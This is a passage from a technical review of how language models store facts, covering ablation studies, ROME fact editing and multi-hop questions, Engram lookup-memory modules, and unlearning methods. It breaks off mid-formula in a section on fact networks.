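They also found that arithmetic, logic and code tasks share many of their most important neurons. The curvature edit, however, harmed arithmetic but left logic almost intact. These findings are compatible because a single neuron takes part in many weight directions, so an edit can remove the directions used for arithmetic while the neuron still functions in other tasks.

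If disabling parts of a model harms one task more than another, the model relies on those parts more for the first task. Those parts may still serve other tasks, especially if the remaining parts can compensate for their loss. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes 54 sets of attention heads, each found by searching for heads whose removal pushes a model's storytelling towards a chosen target. Sets for different targets had many heads in common. Two sets of 20 heads drawn at random from a model with 400 would share one on average (20 × 20 / 400), so overlap well above that level means removing the same heads contributes to several kinds of damage.

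The damage also usually comes from several parts rather than a single crucial one. With a set of heads removed, the model in that study typically answered 4 of 15 questions correctly. Restoring the single most helpful head raised this to 5.5, and restoring all of them raised it to 8. Similarly, when Shomali and colleagues pruned random portions of their mathematics weights, accuracy fell roughly in line with the share removed, and it mattered little which weights they chose.

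## Editing one fact and asking questions that depend on it

Disabling heads or neurons usually affects many facts and skills at once, whereas model editing targets a single fact. Edited models often state the new fact correctly and still fail multi-hop questions that depend on it. They may be able to link facts but not have the new one available where the linking happens.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

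Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known editing method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, retrieves facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the landmark's name, and restored the original residual stream at one token and one layer at a time. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer (here "Seattle") by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector in a middle layer, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward blocks contributed far more to this effect than attention did.

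Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), therefore changes the feed-forward block of one middle layer. It treats the block's second matrix, W, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the pattern of neuron activity at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over 50 random lead-in texts. The value Wk is what the block adds to the residual stream.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME searches for a new value v* that makes the model complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris". A penalty discourages values that change how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the landmark remains a tower. ROME then replaces W with

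W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C = KKᵀ and the columns of K are keys collected from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by k confirms that the new matrix returns the new value:

W′k = Wk + (v* − Wk)(kᵀC⁻¹k) / (kᵀC⁻¹k) = v*

The formula solves a least-squares problem. Meng and colleagues assume that W already maps the old keys K to their values V with the smallest possible squared error, which implies WC = VKᵀ. They choose W′ to fit those pairs as closely as possible while mapping k exactly to v*. If the vector Λ is the Lagrange multiplier for the condition W′k = v*, the best W′ satisfies W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting WC = VKᵀ gives (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, so W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Substituting this into W′k = v* gives Λ = (v* − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

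C determines how much the edit affects other inputs. For any other key q, the output changes by (v* − Wk) multiplied by the fraction kᵀC⁻¹q / kᵀC⁻¹k. Suppose a block has two neurons, k is (1, 1), and C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that on ordinary text the first neuron is typically ten times as active as the second. An input that activates only the first neuron receives about 1 percent of the change, and one that activates only the second receives 99 percent. Without C in the formula, each would receive 50 percent.

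C therefore protects the outputs that ordinary text uses most by pushing the edit into rarely used input directions. The curvature edit of Merullo and colleagues uses a similar table of activations but deletes little-used directions instead of writing into them. C does not protect any particular fact, so the edited model may also place another landmark in Paris if its key resembles the Space Needle's.

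ROME works very well on simple tests. Meng and colleagues used it to write false facts into GPT-2 XL one at a time, then checked whether the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. It did so for essentially all the edited prompts and 96.4 percent of reworded ones. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer remained more probable in 75.4 percent of cases, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. But the edits work in only one direction. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris does not make it name the Space Needle when asked for a landmark in Paris.

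### Questions whose answers should change

Suppose we ask the edited model which currency people use in the city where the Space Needle stands. The right answer has changed from the dollar to the euro. The model has to retrieve Paris from the rewritten matrix and then retrieve the currency used in Paris, a fact the edit did not change.

The model could get this question wrong in several ways without having lost the ability to link two facts. The question may produce a key unlike the one ROME used, in which case the model retrieves Seattle and answers "dollar". Paris may appear in the residual stream too late for the remaining layers to look up its currency. Or the edit may be so strong that the model answers "Paris" instead of naming a currency.

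Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built *MQuAKE*, the standard benchmark for such questions. They took chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, kept only those in which GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could recall every fact separately, and changed one or more of the facts. In one example, the model must name the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The original chain runs from Andrew Stanton to Pixar to Emeryville. The edits make James Watt the creator and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The model must supply the unedited fact that Watt worked at the university and answer "Beijing".

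Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5 percent of the original questions correctly, although it could recall each fact separately. After ROME edits, it answered only 7.4 percent of the changed questions correctly, even though it could recall every fact in the chain in 84.6 percent of cases. Scoring was lenient, because a correct answer to any one of a question's three wordings was enough. On a second set of questions, based on real changes such as Rishi Sunak replacing Boris Johnson as British prime minister, the score fell from 34.3 to 0.3 percent.

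Because of the compositionality gap, the fair baseline is 40.5 percent, not 100. The edit accounts only for the 33-point drop below that baseline.

### Where the new fact gets stuck

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how the drop depends on which layer ROME edits. The tests used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and two-hop questions that the model had to answer without writing out any steps. The edit changed the first fact in 240 questions and the second fact in 359. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column, from a separate test, shows how often similar subjects kept their true answer.

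| Layers edited | First fact, reworded | Two-hop, first fact edited | Second fact, reworded | Two-hop, second fact edited | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 | 69.3 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 | 65.6 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 | 17.0 |

Late edits generalize badly. With the edit at layer 20, the model answered a reworded question with the new first fact only 31.7 percent of the time. This is because, under the formula for W′, an input receives the full change only if its key matches k. The cosine similarity between the keys for the original and reworded prompts fell from about 0.8 at layer 5 to about 0.5 at layer 25.

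The best layer to edit also depends on whether the edit changes the first or second fact needed to answer the question. If ROME edits layer 20 to move the Space Needle to Paris, the model retrieves Paris after most of the layers that could have looked up the euro. If the edit instead gives Paris a new currency, a question about the Eiffel Tower requires the model to work out first that the tower is in Paris, so the new currency has to be stored in a later layer. Dividing each two-hop score by the score on the reworded fact roughly corrects for edits that generalize poorly. Between layers 5 and 20, the adjusted score falls from 31 to 10 percent when the edit changes the first fact and rises from 5 to 36 percent when it changes the second.

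The third problem is that the edited model sometimes answers a two-hop question with the edited first-hop answer. In one count, a model with the first fact edited at layer 5 answered 85 two-hop questions correctly. When He and colleagues removed the edited first-hop answer from the model's options, the count rose to 121. The unedited model got 121 right, or 125 with the same restriction. So in many cases the edited model had found the equivalent of "euro" but ranked it below "Paris". The counts do not match the accuracies in the table, presumably because the questions or the marking differed. Even so, the comparison is among the best evidence that linking survives an edit.

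He et al. suggest that ROME overrides the old fact without erasing it. In 46 percent of cases, the original answer was still among the edited model's ten most likely tokens.

To deal with late arrival and poor generalization, they wrote the same fact into several layers. With six copies, the average two-hop score was 31.6 percent, up from 16.1 percent for the best single layer. All of the gain came from questions in which the edit changed the second fact. When the edit changed the first fact, the score fell from 28.3 to 23.3 percent.

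When the edit changes the second fact, the edited answer is also the answer to the whole question, so a model that gives it too readily will score well without linking the two facts. The six copies made the model give the edited answer too readily, since only 17 percent of similar subjects kept their true answer. Its text also became highly repetitive. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain reflects better reasoning.

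### Editing the route as well as the fact

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, traced how GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters, 36 layers) processes linked facts. They patched one attention head at a time between prompts with different subjects and measured the effect on the intermediate fact and on the final answer. The median layer was 23 for heads that mainly affected the intermediate fact and 31 for heads that mainly affected the final answer. More than half of the 54 heads with a noticeable effect contributed to both, so the two steps overlap considerably.

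ROME changes none of these heads. Zhao and colleagues' method, MCircKE, finds the connections that matter most for a multi-hop prompt, including those through attention heads, and trains small additions to the weights of those connections only. The table compares the two methods on a corrected version of MQuAKE.

| Model | ROME, single facts | ROME, multi-hop | MCircKE, single facts | MCircKE, multi-hop |
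|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 53.0% | 15.0% | 64.9% | 50.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 61.5% | 12.5% | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| GPT-J | 52.5% | 23.2% | 85.2% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.8% | 39.0% | 87.9% | 46.2% |

In a further test on 1,000 cases, GPT-2 Large scored 58.9 percent on single facts but 26.0 percent on multi-hop questions when only its feed-forward blocks were trained. Training the selected connections instead raised the scores to 73.2 percent on single facts and 67.7 percent on multi-hop questions, while training an equal number of random connections gave 26.4 and 15.1 percent. All three methods used the same training facts and no multi-hop questions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a new fact needs a route to the layers that use it.

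Their method chooses the connections with a prompt that chains the original facts behind the test question, which reveals in advance which link the question will require. Someone updating a real model would not have that information. The method also helps much less on Qwen, the newest of the four models, where a gap of about 42 points remains between single facts and multi-hop questions. Some of that gap would probably exist without any editing.

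### Writing out the steps

A chain of thought should solve the problem of late arrival, because once a model has written that the Space Needle is in Paris, Paris is part of the text and the model can use all its layers to look up the currency. When Zhong and colleagues let GPT-J write out its steps, its score after ROME edits rose from 7.4 to 19.9 percent on the invented changes and from 0.3 to 11.3 percent on the real ones. The score on the invented changes is still about half the 39.5 percent the unedited model scored on the original questions with a chain of thought.

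Newer studies also find that edited models still have trouble with questions that depend on the edited fact, even when they write out their reasoning. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song et al., 2026) reports that edited models often return to the old fact partway through their reasoning. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei et al., 2026) compared several editors on MQuAKE with a chain of thought. Its own method, which stores edits in a lookup memory, was nearly three times as accurate as the best of the others.

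Putting the new facts in the prompt works much better. Zhong and colleagues left GPT-J's weights unchanged, prompted it to split each question into smaller ones, and supplied the relevant edited fact whenever it contradicted the model's answer. GPT-J then correctly answered 38.9 percent of the changed questions, nearly matching its original score. It can evidently reason from invented facts about as well as from real ones. Its score fell to 14.2 percent when the system had to pick the relevant facts from the edits for 3,000 questions, so finding the right fact was a large part of the difficulty.

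The contrast is greater in a stronger model. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B answered 8.8 percent of MQuAKE questions correctly after ROME edits. The model scored 72.6 percent with RAE, which leaves the weights unchanged and supplies the relevant facts as text, and 90.2 percent after training on examples of how to reason from supplied facts. The ROME score is far below the 39.0 percent that Zhao and colleagues report for a Qwen model of the same size, so the gap between ROME and the other methods depends heavily on the prompts, the marking and the version of the benchmark.

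In one ablation, Wu, Ding and colleagues trained a version of Qwen to give only the final answer. When the prompt contained just the relevant facts, this version scored 92.0 percent, compared with 93.8 percent for the version that wrote out its reasoning. When the prompt also contained four irrelevant facts for each question, the scores fell to 38.4 and 87.5 percent, respectively. Writing out the steps mainly helped the model ignore irrelevant facts and was hardly necessary for linking the relevant ones.

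Copying could explain some of this, because one of the edited facts contains the final answer in 1,852 of the 3,000 test questions. But even if the answer-only version got all of those right, it must have answered about 79 percent of the other 1,148 correctly to reach 92.0 percent overall. Both versions had been trained on similar questions, so a model without that training might do worse.

A right answer does not guarantee sound steps either. A follow-up, *Reason-KE++* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), tested rewarding a model only for correct final answers. The model's accuracy rose, but only 19 percent of its solutions had the right number of steps.

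### Is the reasoning damaged?

Most of this evidence suggests that a single edit leaves a model's ability to link facts largely intact, but that the new fact often doesn't reach the layers where it is needed. Multi-hop failures after an edit are therefore poor evidence that reasoning is more fragile than recall. A failure on the Space Needle question, for example, could come entirely from a missing or misplaced fact. By contrast, removing a layer can make a model get sums wrong even when the prompt contains all the numbers.

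The evidence is still indirect, since the models that reasoned well from supplied facts had not received a ROME edit. A direct test would give an edited model questions that depend on the new fact, with that fact stated in the prompt, and multi-hop questions unrelated to the edit. If the model did as well on both as it did before editing, the edit had not harmed its reasoning. General benchmarks are only a rough substitute for this test. Zhao and colleagues found that ROME edits changed scores on MMLU by 0.06 percent and on a test of common sense by 0.41 percent, but models as old as GPT-2 score little better than guessing on MMLU, so an edit could hardly lower their scores.

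Supplying a fact as text does not always work. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) examines systems in which Llama-3.1-8B splits a question into steps and a second component replaces outdated answers. After a replacement, the model often did not continue with the next step the question required, so an unexpected fact can evidently disrupt the model's plan as well as its answer.

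Edits can also damage models that always reason in writing. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) edited Vision-R1, which writes out its reasoning about an image before it answers. After edits by fine-tuning or by an editor called WISE, none of the model's outputs kept the required format, and between 18.5 and 68 percent were repetitive or garbled. A missing format marker is weak evidence of damaged reasoning, but a model that produces garbled text cannot reason in writing. When the researchers put the new facts in the prompt instead, 85.5 percent of the outputs kept the format and none were garbled.

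Even then, the model sometimes rejected the edit after reasoning about it. Vision-R1, for example, was shown a photograph of the central library of UNAM, Mexico's national university, and told that it was Brasenose College, Oxford. It recognized the building and rejected the new fact, which counts as a failed edit even though the reasoning was sound.

### Many edits in a row

Damage becomes much clearer when researchers edit the same model repeatedly. Ren and colleagues found that most methods that change weights had ruined mathematical reasoning by the 100th successive edit. AlphaEdit, which removes the part of each update that would change the model's outputs for a sample of existing knowledge, did less damage.

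Small side effects can add up over many edits. In the two-neuron example, each edit passed on about 1 percent of its change to the most common inputs. After 100 edits of equal size, the total effect on those inputs would be about 10 percent of a full edit if the changes pointed in random directions, and 100 percent if they all pointed the same way.

Ren and colleagues add that a small change can be large compared with the signal it disturbs. They measure the relative change in a direction as

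R = |c| / s

where c is the change that the edit causes along that direction and s is the typical size of the model's activations there. A change of 0.01 is negligible where activations are usually around 10 (R = 0.001), but it swamps a signal that is usually around 0.001 (R = 10). After 1,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B with MEMIT, an extension of ROME that spreads each edit over several layers, the largest relative changes were in the directions with the weakest signals.

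The curvature experiments make it plausible that some of these directions are used in arithmetic, though the researchers do not claim that the directions are important. But Ikram and colleagues wrote 3,000 facts into a similar model without harming its arithmetic, so the number of edits alone does not determine the damage.

Editing also impairs recall of unedited facts, especially those that resemble the edited ones. Cai and colleagues made 2,000 successive edits with several methods. Before editing, the model preferred the true answer for 86.8 percent of similar subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 43.8 percent and MoEEdit, a more careful method, to 63.5 percent. A more restricted form of fine-tuning kept it at 83.3 percent, but only 15.3 percent of its edits worked.

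On another benchmark, whose unedited facts are chosen at random, the same methods seemed harmless. Accuracy was 41.6 percent before editing, 43.1 percent after fine-tuning and 44.4 percent after MoEEdit. Meng and colleagues had warned that random facts are a poor test because an edit is most likely to affect related subjects. A study that checks only random facts could therefore miss changes to many facts close to the edits and conclude that recall survives repeated editing.

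Few studies measure knowledge and reasoning in the same edited model, but *ACE* (2025) does so for Qwen3-8B. After edits with ROME, the model scored 65.3 percent on MMLU's exam questions and 75.8 percent on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. After edits with MEMIT, it scored 72.6 and 83.3 percent, so the choice of editor made about the same difference on both tests, between 7 and 8 points. On BIG-Bench Hard, which includes many logic puzzles, the model scored higher after ROME (35.6 percent) than after MEMIT (32.7 percent).

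## Switching off a separate memory module

In an ordinary transformer, nobody knows in advance which weights hold a fact, so an ablation aimed at facts may also impair other abilities. Some recent models store what they learn about particular short strings of text in a separate table. Researchers can switch off this table without changing the rest of the network, which makes it easier to test whether recall and reasoning rely on different parts.

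Cheng, Tian and colleagues built Engram, the best-known module of this kind, at Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and introduced it in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026).

### From a name to a vector

An ordinary model needs several layers to recognize a name. Cheng and colleagues reprint an example from earlier researchers, who translated a model's vector for the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into text at each layer. In the first two layers, the vector stood for a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 4 it stood for a royal title, and only at layer 6 did it stand for Diana. The words in a fixed phrase always belong together, so a table could supply much of this information directly.

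When a model with Engram reaches "Wales", the module takes the last two tokens, "of Wales", and the last three, "Princess of Wales" (if each word is one token). It uses eight hash functions, which are fixed formulas that turn a sequence into a row number, because a table with a row for every possible sequence would be far too large. Each function picks one row for each of the two sequences. Unrelated sequences sometimes share a row, but rarely under all eight functions. The module joins the 16 retrieved vectors, which the model learned during training, into one long vector, e.

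The same words always retrieve the same e, even where it doesn't fit the context, so a gate controls how much of it enters the main network. Two learned matrices turn e into a key, k = W_K e, and a value, v = W_V e. The gate is

α = σ( norm(h) · norm(k) / √d )

where h is the residual stream vector at that position, d is its length, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The module adds αv to the residual stream, plus a small term that also draws on earlier positions.

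Ignoring learned scaling factors, the expression in parentheses equals √d cos θ, where θ is the angle between h and k. In the main model d is 2,560, so √d is about 51. The gate is 0.5 when the vectors are at right angles. A cosine of just 0.1 raises it to 0.99, and a cosine of −0.1 lowers it to 0.01. In the published examples, the gate opens strongly at the end of "Princess of Wales". "Diana" lies outside the three-token window, so identifying the princess still depends on the attention heads.

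### Results with the memory off

The main Engram model has 26.7 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of them in the tables, which feed into layers 2 and 15 of 30. Cheng and colleagues suppressed the module's output while the trained model answered questions. The model kept 29 to 44 percent of its score on factual benchmarks (lowest on TriviaQA) and 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension, where the prompt contains the text (highest on C3, a Chinese test). Open-book answers also survived the curvature edit better than closed-book ones, but the gap is much wider here.

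The test formats exaggerate the gap somewhat, because guessing earns points on C3, which is multiple choice, but almost none on TriviaQA.

A more serious problem is that the model was never trained to work without the module, so switching it off gives the later layers input unlike any they received in training. Cheng and colleagues expect this mismatch to add noise on tasks that mix several abilities, so they concentrate on factual recall and reading comprehension, which they describe as the two extremes. Losses on reasoning tests would then fall between those two, anywhere from slight to severe. Finding an answer in a passage may take only one step, so reading comprehension can't substitute for reasoning tests.

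Later results suggest that the memory matters mostly for obscure facts. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a released model with 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion more in Engram tables. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set all the tables in this model to zero and did the same to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has a similar gated memory. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

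| Test | DeepSeek, intact | DeepSeek, memory zeroed | Qwen, intact | Qwen, memory zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (many obscure subjects) | 52.4 | 15.6 | 39.6 | 26.7 |
| Natural Questions, closed-book | 32.7 | 23.4 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| TriviaQA | 82.8 | 68.4 | 75.4 | 65.7 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exam questions) | 89.5 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 84.3 |

With its memory module switched off, the DeepSeek model kept 30 percent of its PopQA score but 83 percent of its TriviaQA score, compared with 29 percent on TriviaQA in the original experiment. One likely reason is that the newer model has a far larger main network and trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 262 billion, so the main network may have learned the better-known facts. The original 29 percent is therefore a poor guide to what larger models would keep.

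Chen and colleagues also stored the tables at about one bit per number, a much milder form of damage. This lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 6.2 points on the quarter of PopQA questions with the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects, and by 1.5 points on the quarter with the most-viewed. In the question of who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, the gate is about 0.04 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The intact model correctly named Anthony Burgess, while the version with one-bit tables named Ellen Gilchrist. Even with the tables at zero, the answers stayed well formed but had the wrong facts.

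It is less clear what the model has lost. The rows for "Pianoplayers" may contain information about Burgess, or only help the model recognize the title, with the link to Burgess stored in the main network. Cheng and colleagues call the module the primary repository for the model's knowledge, but their Diana example is about recognizing a name. To find out, one could switch off the memory and describe the book in the prompt without naming its author. If the model then answered "Burgess", the main network must hold the link.

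### Better reasoning with a separate memory

Cheng and colleagues found that giving a model a separate table for familiar phrases improved its reasoning more than its factual recall, which suggests that the two are not fully independent. They compared the Engram model, which has such tables, with a model that had no memory module but the same number of parameters, computation per token and training text. To make room for the tables, they removed 17 of the 72 experts (alternative feed-forward blocks) in each layer.

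| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and other hard tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| MATH | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| GSM8K | 58.4 | 60.6 |
| MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA | 19.2 | 19.4 |

The gain in programming may not be real. A version with more than three times as much memory scored only 38.4 percent on HumanEval, close to the score of the model without memory. The same version improved further on BIG-Bench Hard and GSM8K, to 57.5 and 62.6 percent, which makes those gains more credible.

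Cheng and colleagues think the lookup frees the early layers from recognizing familiar phrases, which leaves more layers for everything else. To test this, they converted the residual stream at each layer into token scores, as the model normally does only after its last layer. With Engram, these scores approached the model's final prediction at earlier layers than without it. They also found that the vectors at layer 5 with Engram were most similar to those at about layer 12 without it.

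This explanation would fit the evidence that removing half of a model's layers hurts mathematics more than general knowledge. But the comparison between layers used the last tokens of named entities, where a lookup should help most, so it doesn't show that the model has seven extra layers for a word problem.

Attention may also benefit from the memory module. The researchers trained the models further on long texts, then tested them on variable tracking, which requires following a chain of assignments scattered through a long prompt. The Engram model scored 87.2 percent and the ordinary one 77.0, even though the researchers had chosen a version of the Engram model that predicted text no better than the ordinary one before that training. Variable tracking takes several dependent steps and needs no outside facts, so it is closer to multi-step reasoning than the reading tests in the ablation.

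A memory module can also lower accuracy. In *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a module to each of two existing Qwen models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and tested them on biology and chemistry problems. In the smaller model, accuracy rose from 46 to 53 percent on questions about laboratory protocols but fell from 63 to 56 percent on understanding molecules. The larger model, after some fine-tuning, scored 60 percent on the protocol questions without the memory and 39 percent with it. These models were not trained with the module from the start, so they may use it less well than DeepSeek's. Still, retrieved information can evidently make a model miss questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

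### Writing new facts into the memory

A separate table should make facts easier to edit, since an editor can work without changing the main network. Cai and colleagues tested this with EngramEdit on LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in tables indexed by sequences of two to four tokens. The model has no gate and averages the retrieved vectors into the first layer's input, so the results may not carry over exactly to DeepSeek's design.

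EngramEdit begins much as ROME does, by searching for a change b to the vector at the end of the subject's name that makes the model give the new answer. It does this for the original prompt and four rewordings together, because different wordings can retrieve different rows. It then spreads the change over the rows involved. For a single wording, it chooses the updates u₂, u₃ and u₄ to the two-, three- and four-token entries that minimize

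|u₂ + u₃ + u₄ − b|² + λ₂|u₂|² + λ₃|u₃|² + λ₄|u₄|²

The penalties λ are larger for short or common sequences, which other texts are more likely to contain. Setting the derivatives to zero makes each update proportional to 1/λ. With the published settings and sequences too rare to appear in the reference text, the penalties are 0.41 for the two-token entry, 0.11 for the three-token entry and 0.06 for the four-token entry. These entries then receive 8, 31 and 57 percent of the change, respectively. An edit to "the Princess of Wales" would barely alter what the model retrieves for "of Wales".

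After 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a set of false facts, the model preferred the new answer on 99.5 percent of the edited prompts and 97.0 percent of reworded ones. On prompts about similar subjects, it preferred the true answer 85.2 percent of the time, down from 86.8 percent before editing. The edits leave the main network's weights unchanged, and a prompt that contains none of the edited sequences goes through exactly the same calculation as before.

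Cai and colleagues then switched off the updates for one fact at a time, an average of fewer than five of the 9,253 updates. This reversed the edits on 5,228 of the 5,850 prompts where they had worked, while switching off the same number of unrelated updates reversed none. The new answers therefore depend on those few updates. The researchers point out that the test removes only what the edit added, so it doesn't show where the model kept the original fact. That fact was still available somewhere, because the model usually preferred it again once the updates were off.

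Multi-hop questions are harder. The table shows the percentage of MQuAKE questions that the edited model answered correctly. Among the other methods, ordinary fine-tuning performed best overall.

| Facts to link | EngramEdit, direct answer | EngramEdit, chain of thought | Fine-tuning, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 | 36.9 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 20.1 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 15.1 | 9.7 |

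With a chain of thought, EngramEdit answered about 25 percent of all the questions correctly, compared with 8.5 percent for fine-tuning. Without one, it did no better than fine-tuning. The memory retrieves facts using the words in the text, which may explain the difference. In one case, the edits make the football coach Fernando Santos a British citizen and Emmerson Mnangagwa the British head of state, and the question asks who heads the country of which Santos is a citizen. The model may work out "United Kingdom" internally, but it can retrieve the second edit only after writing those words down, because they don't appear in the question.

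This is a stricter version of the problem with ROME, which may insert a new fact at too late a layer for the remaining layers to use it. Other ways of adding facts have similar problems. *User as Engram* (2026) reports that small trainable additions to a model's weights can store facts about one user, and that the model recalls these facts almost perfectly when asked directly but often fails indirect questions about them.

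EngramEdit failed on three-quarters of the questions even with a chain of thought. It is unclear how much of this failure comes from editing and how much from the compositionality gap without the unedited model's score on the original questions.

### What carries over to ordinary models

These experiments show that a model can keep much of its factual recall in a part that researchers can remove or rewrite separately, but ordinary models may not be built that way. The model without Engram scored 48.8 percent on TriviaQA, almost as high as the model with it, so it must hold nearly as many of these facts in weights that may also do other work. Training with a table encourages a separation between factual recall and other work that might never develop without one.

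The training comparison is better evidence about ordinary models because it included one. That model scored lower on reasoning than the model with a table, which suggests that, without a table, recognizing familiar phrases and working through a problem compete for the same layers. Damage to those layers could then impair both abilities, even if each also relies on separate parts of the model.

Neither ablation settles whether reasoning survives without the memory. Chen and colleagues used no benchmark devoted to arithmetic or logic, which make up only a small part of CMMLU. Reasoning scores from the original model are hard to interpret because the ablation does not match how the model was trained. Researchers could address this mismatch by switching the memory off at random during training, so that the model learns to work with and without it. They could then test the model with the memory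 off, on sums and logic puzzles that need no outside facts.

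## Unlearning facts and recovering them through reasoning

Most models have no memory table that researchers can switch off or rewrite, so developers usually remove a fact by training the model further until it stops giving the answer. After this training, the model can sometimes still give the answer when the question is worded differently, or deduce it from other facts. The training can also damage the model's reasoning.

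### Two ways to train a model to forget

Most unlearning methods adjust the weights to minimize a sum of two losses:

L = L_forget + α L_retain

The forget loss is an average over the material to remove, and the retain loss is an average over material to keep. The weight α sets how much the retain loss counts. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct text.

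Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the training loss on the forget set, so L_forget = log p, where p is the probability the model gives the old answer. This loss is about −0.1 when p is 0.9, −6.9 when p is one in a thousand, and −13.8 when p is one in a million. Because the loss has no lower bound, training keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the old answer. Negative preference optimization (NPO) and a simpler variant, SimNPO, limit the damage by using a loss that levels off as the old answer becomes improbable.

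The alternative is to train on substitute answers, such as "I don't know". The forget loss is then −log q, where q is the probability the model gives the substitute. This loss reaches its minimum, zero, when q is 1. The old answer becomes improbable only because the probabilities of all answers must sum to 1. A model can therefore fully minimize this loss by learning a new response to certain questions while the old fact stays in its weights.

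### Frequent facts resist removal

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested whether facts that a model has seen more often are harder to unlearn in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*. They generated 10,000 fictional biographies, with details such as a birth city, a university and an employer, and trained small models from scratch on them. One group of biographies appeared ten times as often as the rest. The models also saw questions and answers about half of the people, and by the end of training they scored about 80 percent on questions about the other half.

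The researchers then made the models unlearn selected details, training only on questions and not on the biographies. In the smallest model, gradient ascent on questions about people's employers pushed the score on those questions below 20 percent for both frequent and rare biographies. But when the model had to fill in the employer's name while completing a biography, it retained about 20 percentage points more accuracy for frequent biographies than for rare ones.

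This gap between answering and completing grew with model size. Larger models stopped answering the questions but still completed the biographies, so they had learned to suppress an answer in only one format. The comparison was between models of 20 million and 210 million parameters, so the trend may not continue in models of ordinary size.

When the models learned to answer "I don't know", they still completed at least 98 percent of the biographies correctly, whether frequent or rare. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models simply memorized the new response, which they had never seen.

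A second experiment used real facts and OLMo-7B, whose training text is public. The researchers counted how often a country and its capital, or a book and its author, occurred within 200 tokens of each other in that text, and unlearned either 100 frequent or 100 rare facts. The typical frequent fact occurred at least a hundred times as often as the typical rare one. For the same loss of general ability, accuracy on reworded questions fell less for the frequent facts. Even where accuracy fell, the model still classified the correct answers as true about as reliably as before.

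Each experiment makes up for a weakness in the other. Frequent real facts tend to concern famous countries and books, and a model has learned many other facts about these, so something other than frequency could protect them. The invented biographies rule this out because their details are random. However, each repetition of a frequent biography used a newly drawn sentence template, so the wording of those facts probably varied more too. The curvature edit, a very different intervention, also damaged common kinds of fact less than rare ones.

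Unlearning the answer to one question may not carry over to another question about the same fact. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) wrote as many as eight questions about each of several hundred claims from scientific papers and divided the questions into two sets. They unlearned one set and tested the model on both. In OLMo-3-7B, gradient ascent with a retain loss cut accuracy on the unlearned computer science questions from 94.2 to 58.2 percent. Accuracy on the other questions about the same claims fell only from 89.2 to 88.2 percent.

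In some tests, forgetting carried over to questions that had not been unlearned, but the model also lost much broader knowledge. When Paul and colleagues used NPO with a retain loss on medical claims in Llama-3-8B, accuracy fell from 71.9 to 26.7 percent on the unlearned questions and from 56.5 to 15.4 percent on the others. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell from 64.8 to 47.3 percent.

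### Do well-connected facts survive?

Frequent facts also tend to have more links to other facts. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied these links directly, using the Harry Potter novels and Wikipedia articles about US senators who served between 2000 and 2010. For each subject, they built a network in which two people, places or things are neighbors if they appear together in the text. They then scored each prompt with

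score = Σ f(n) × 0.85^h(n)

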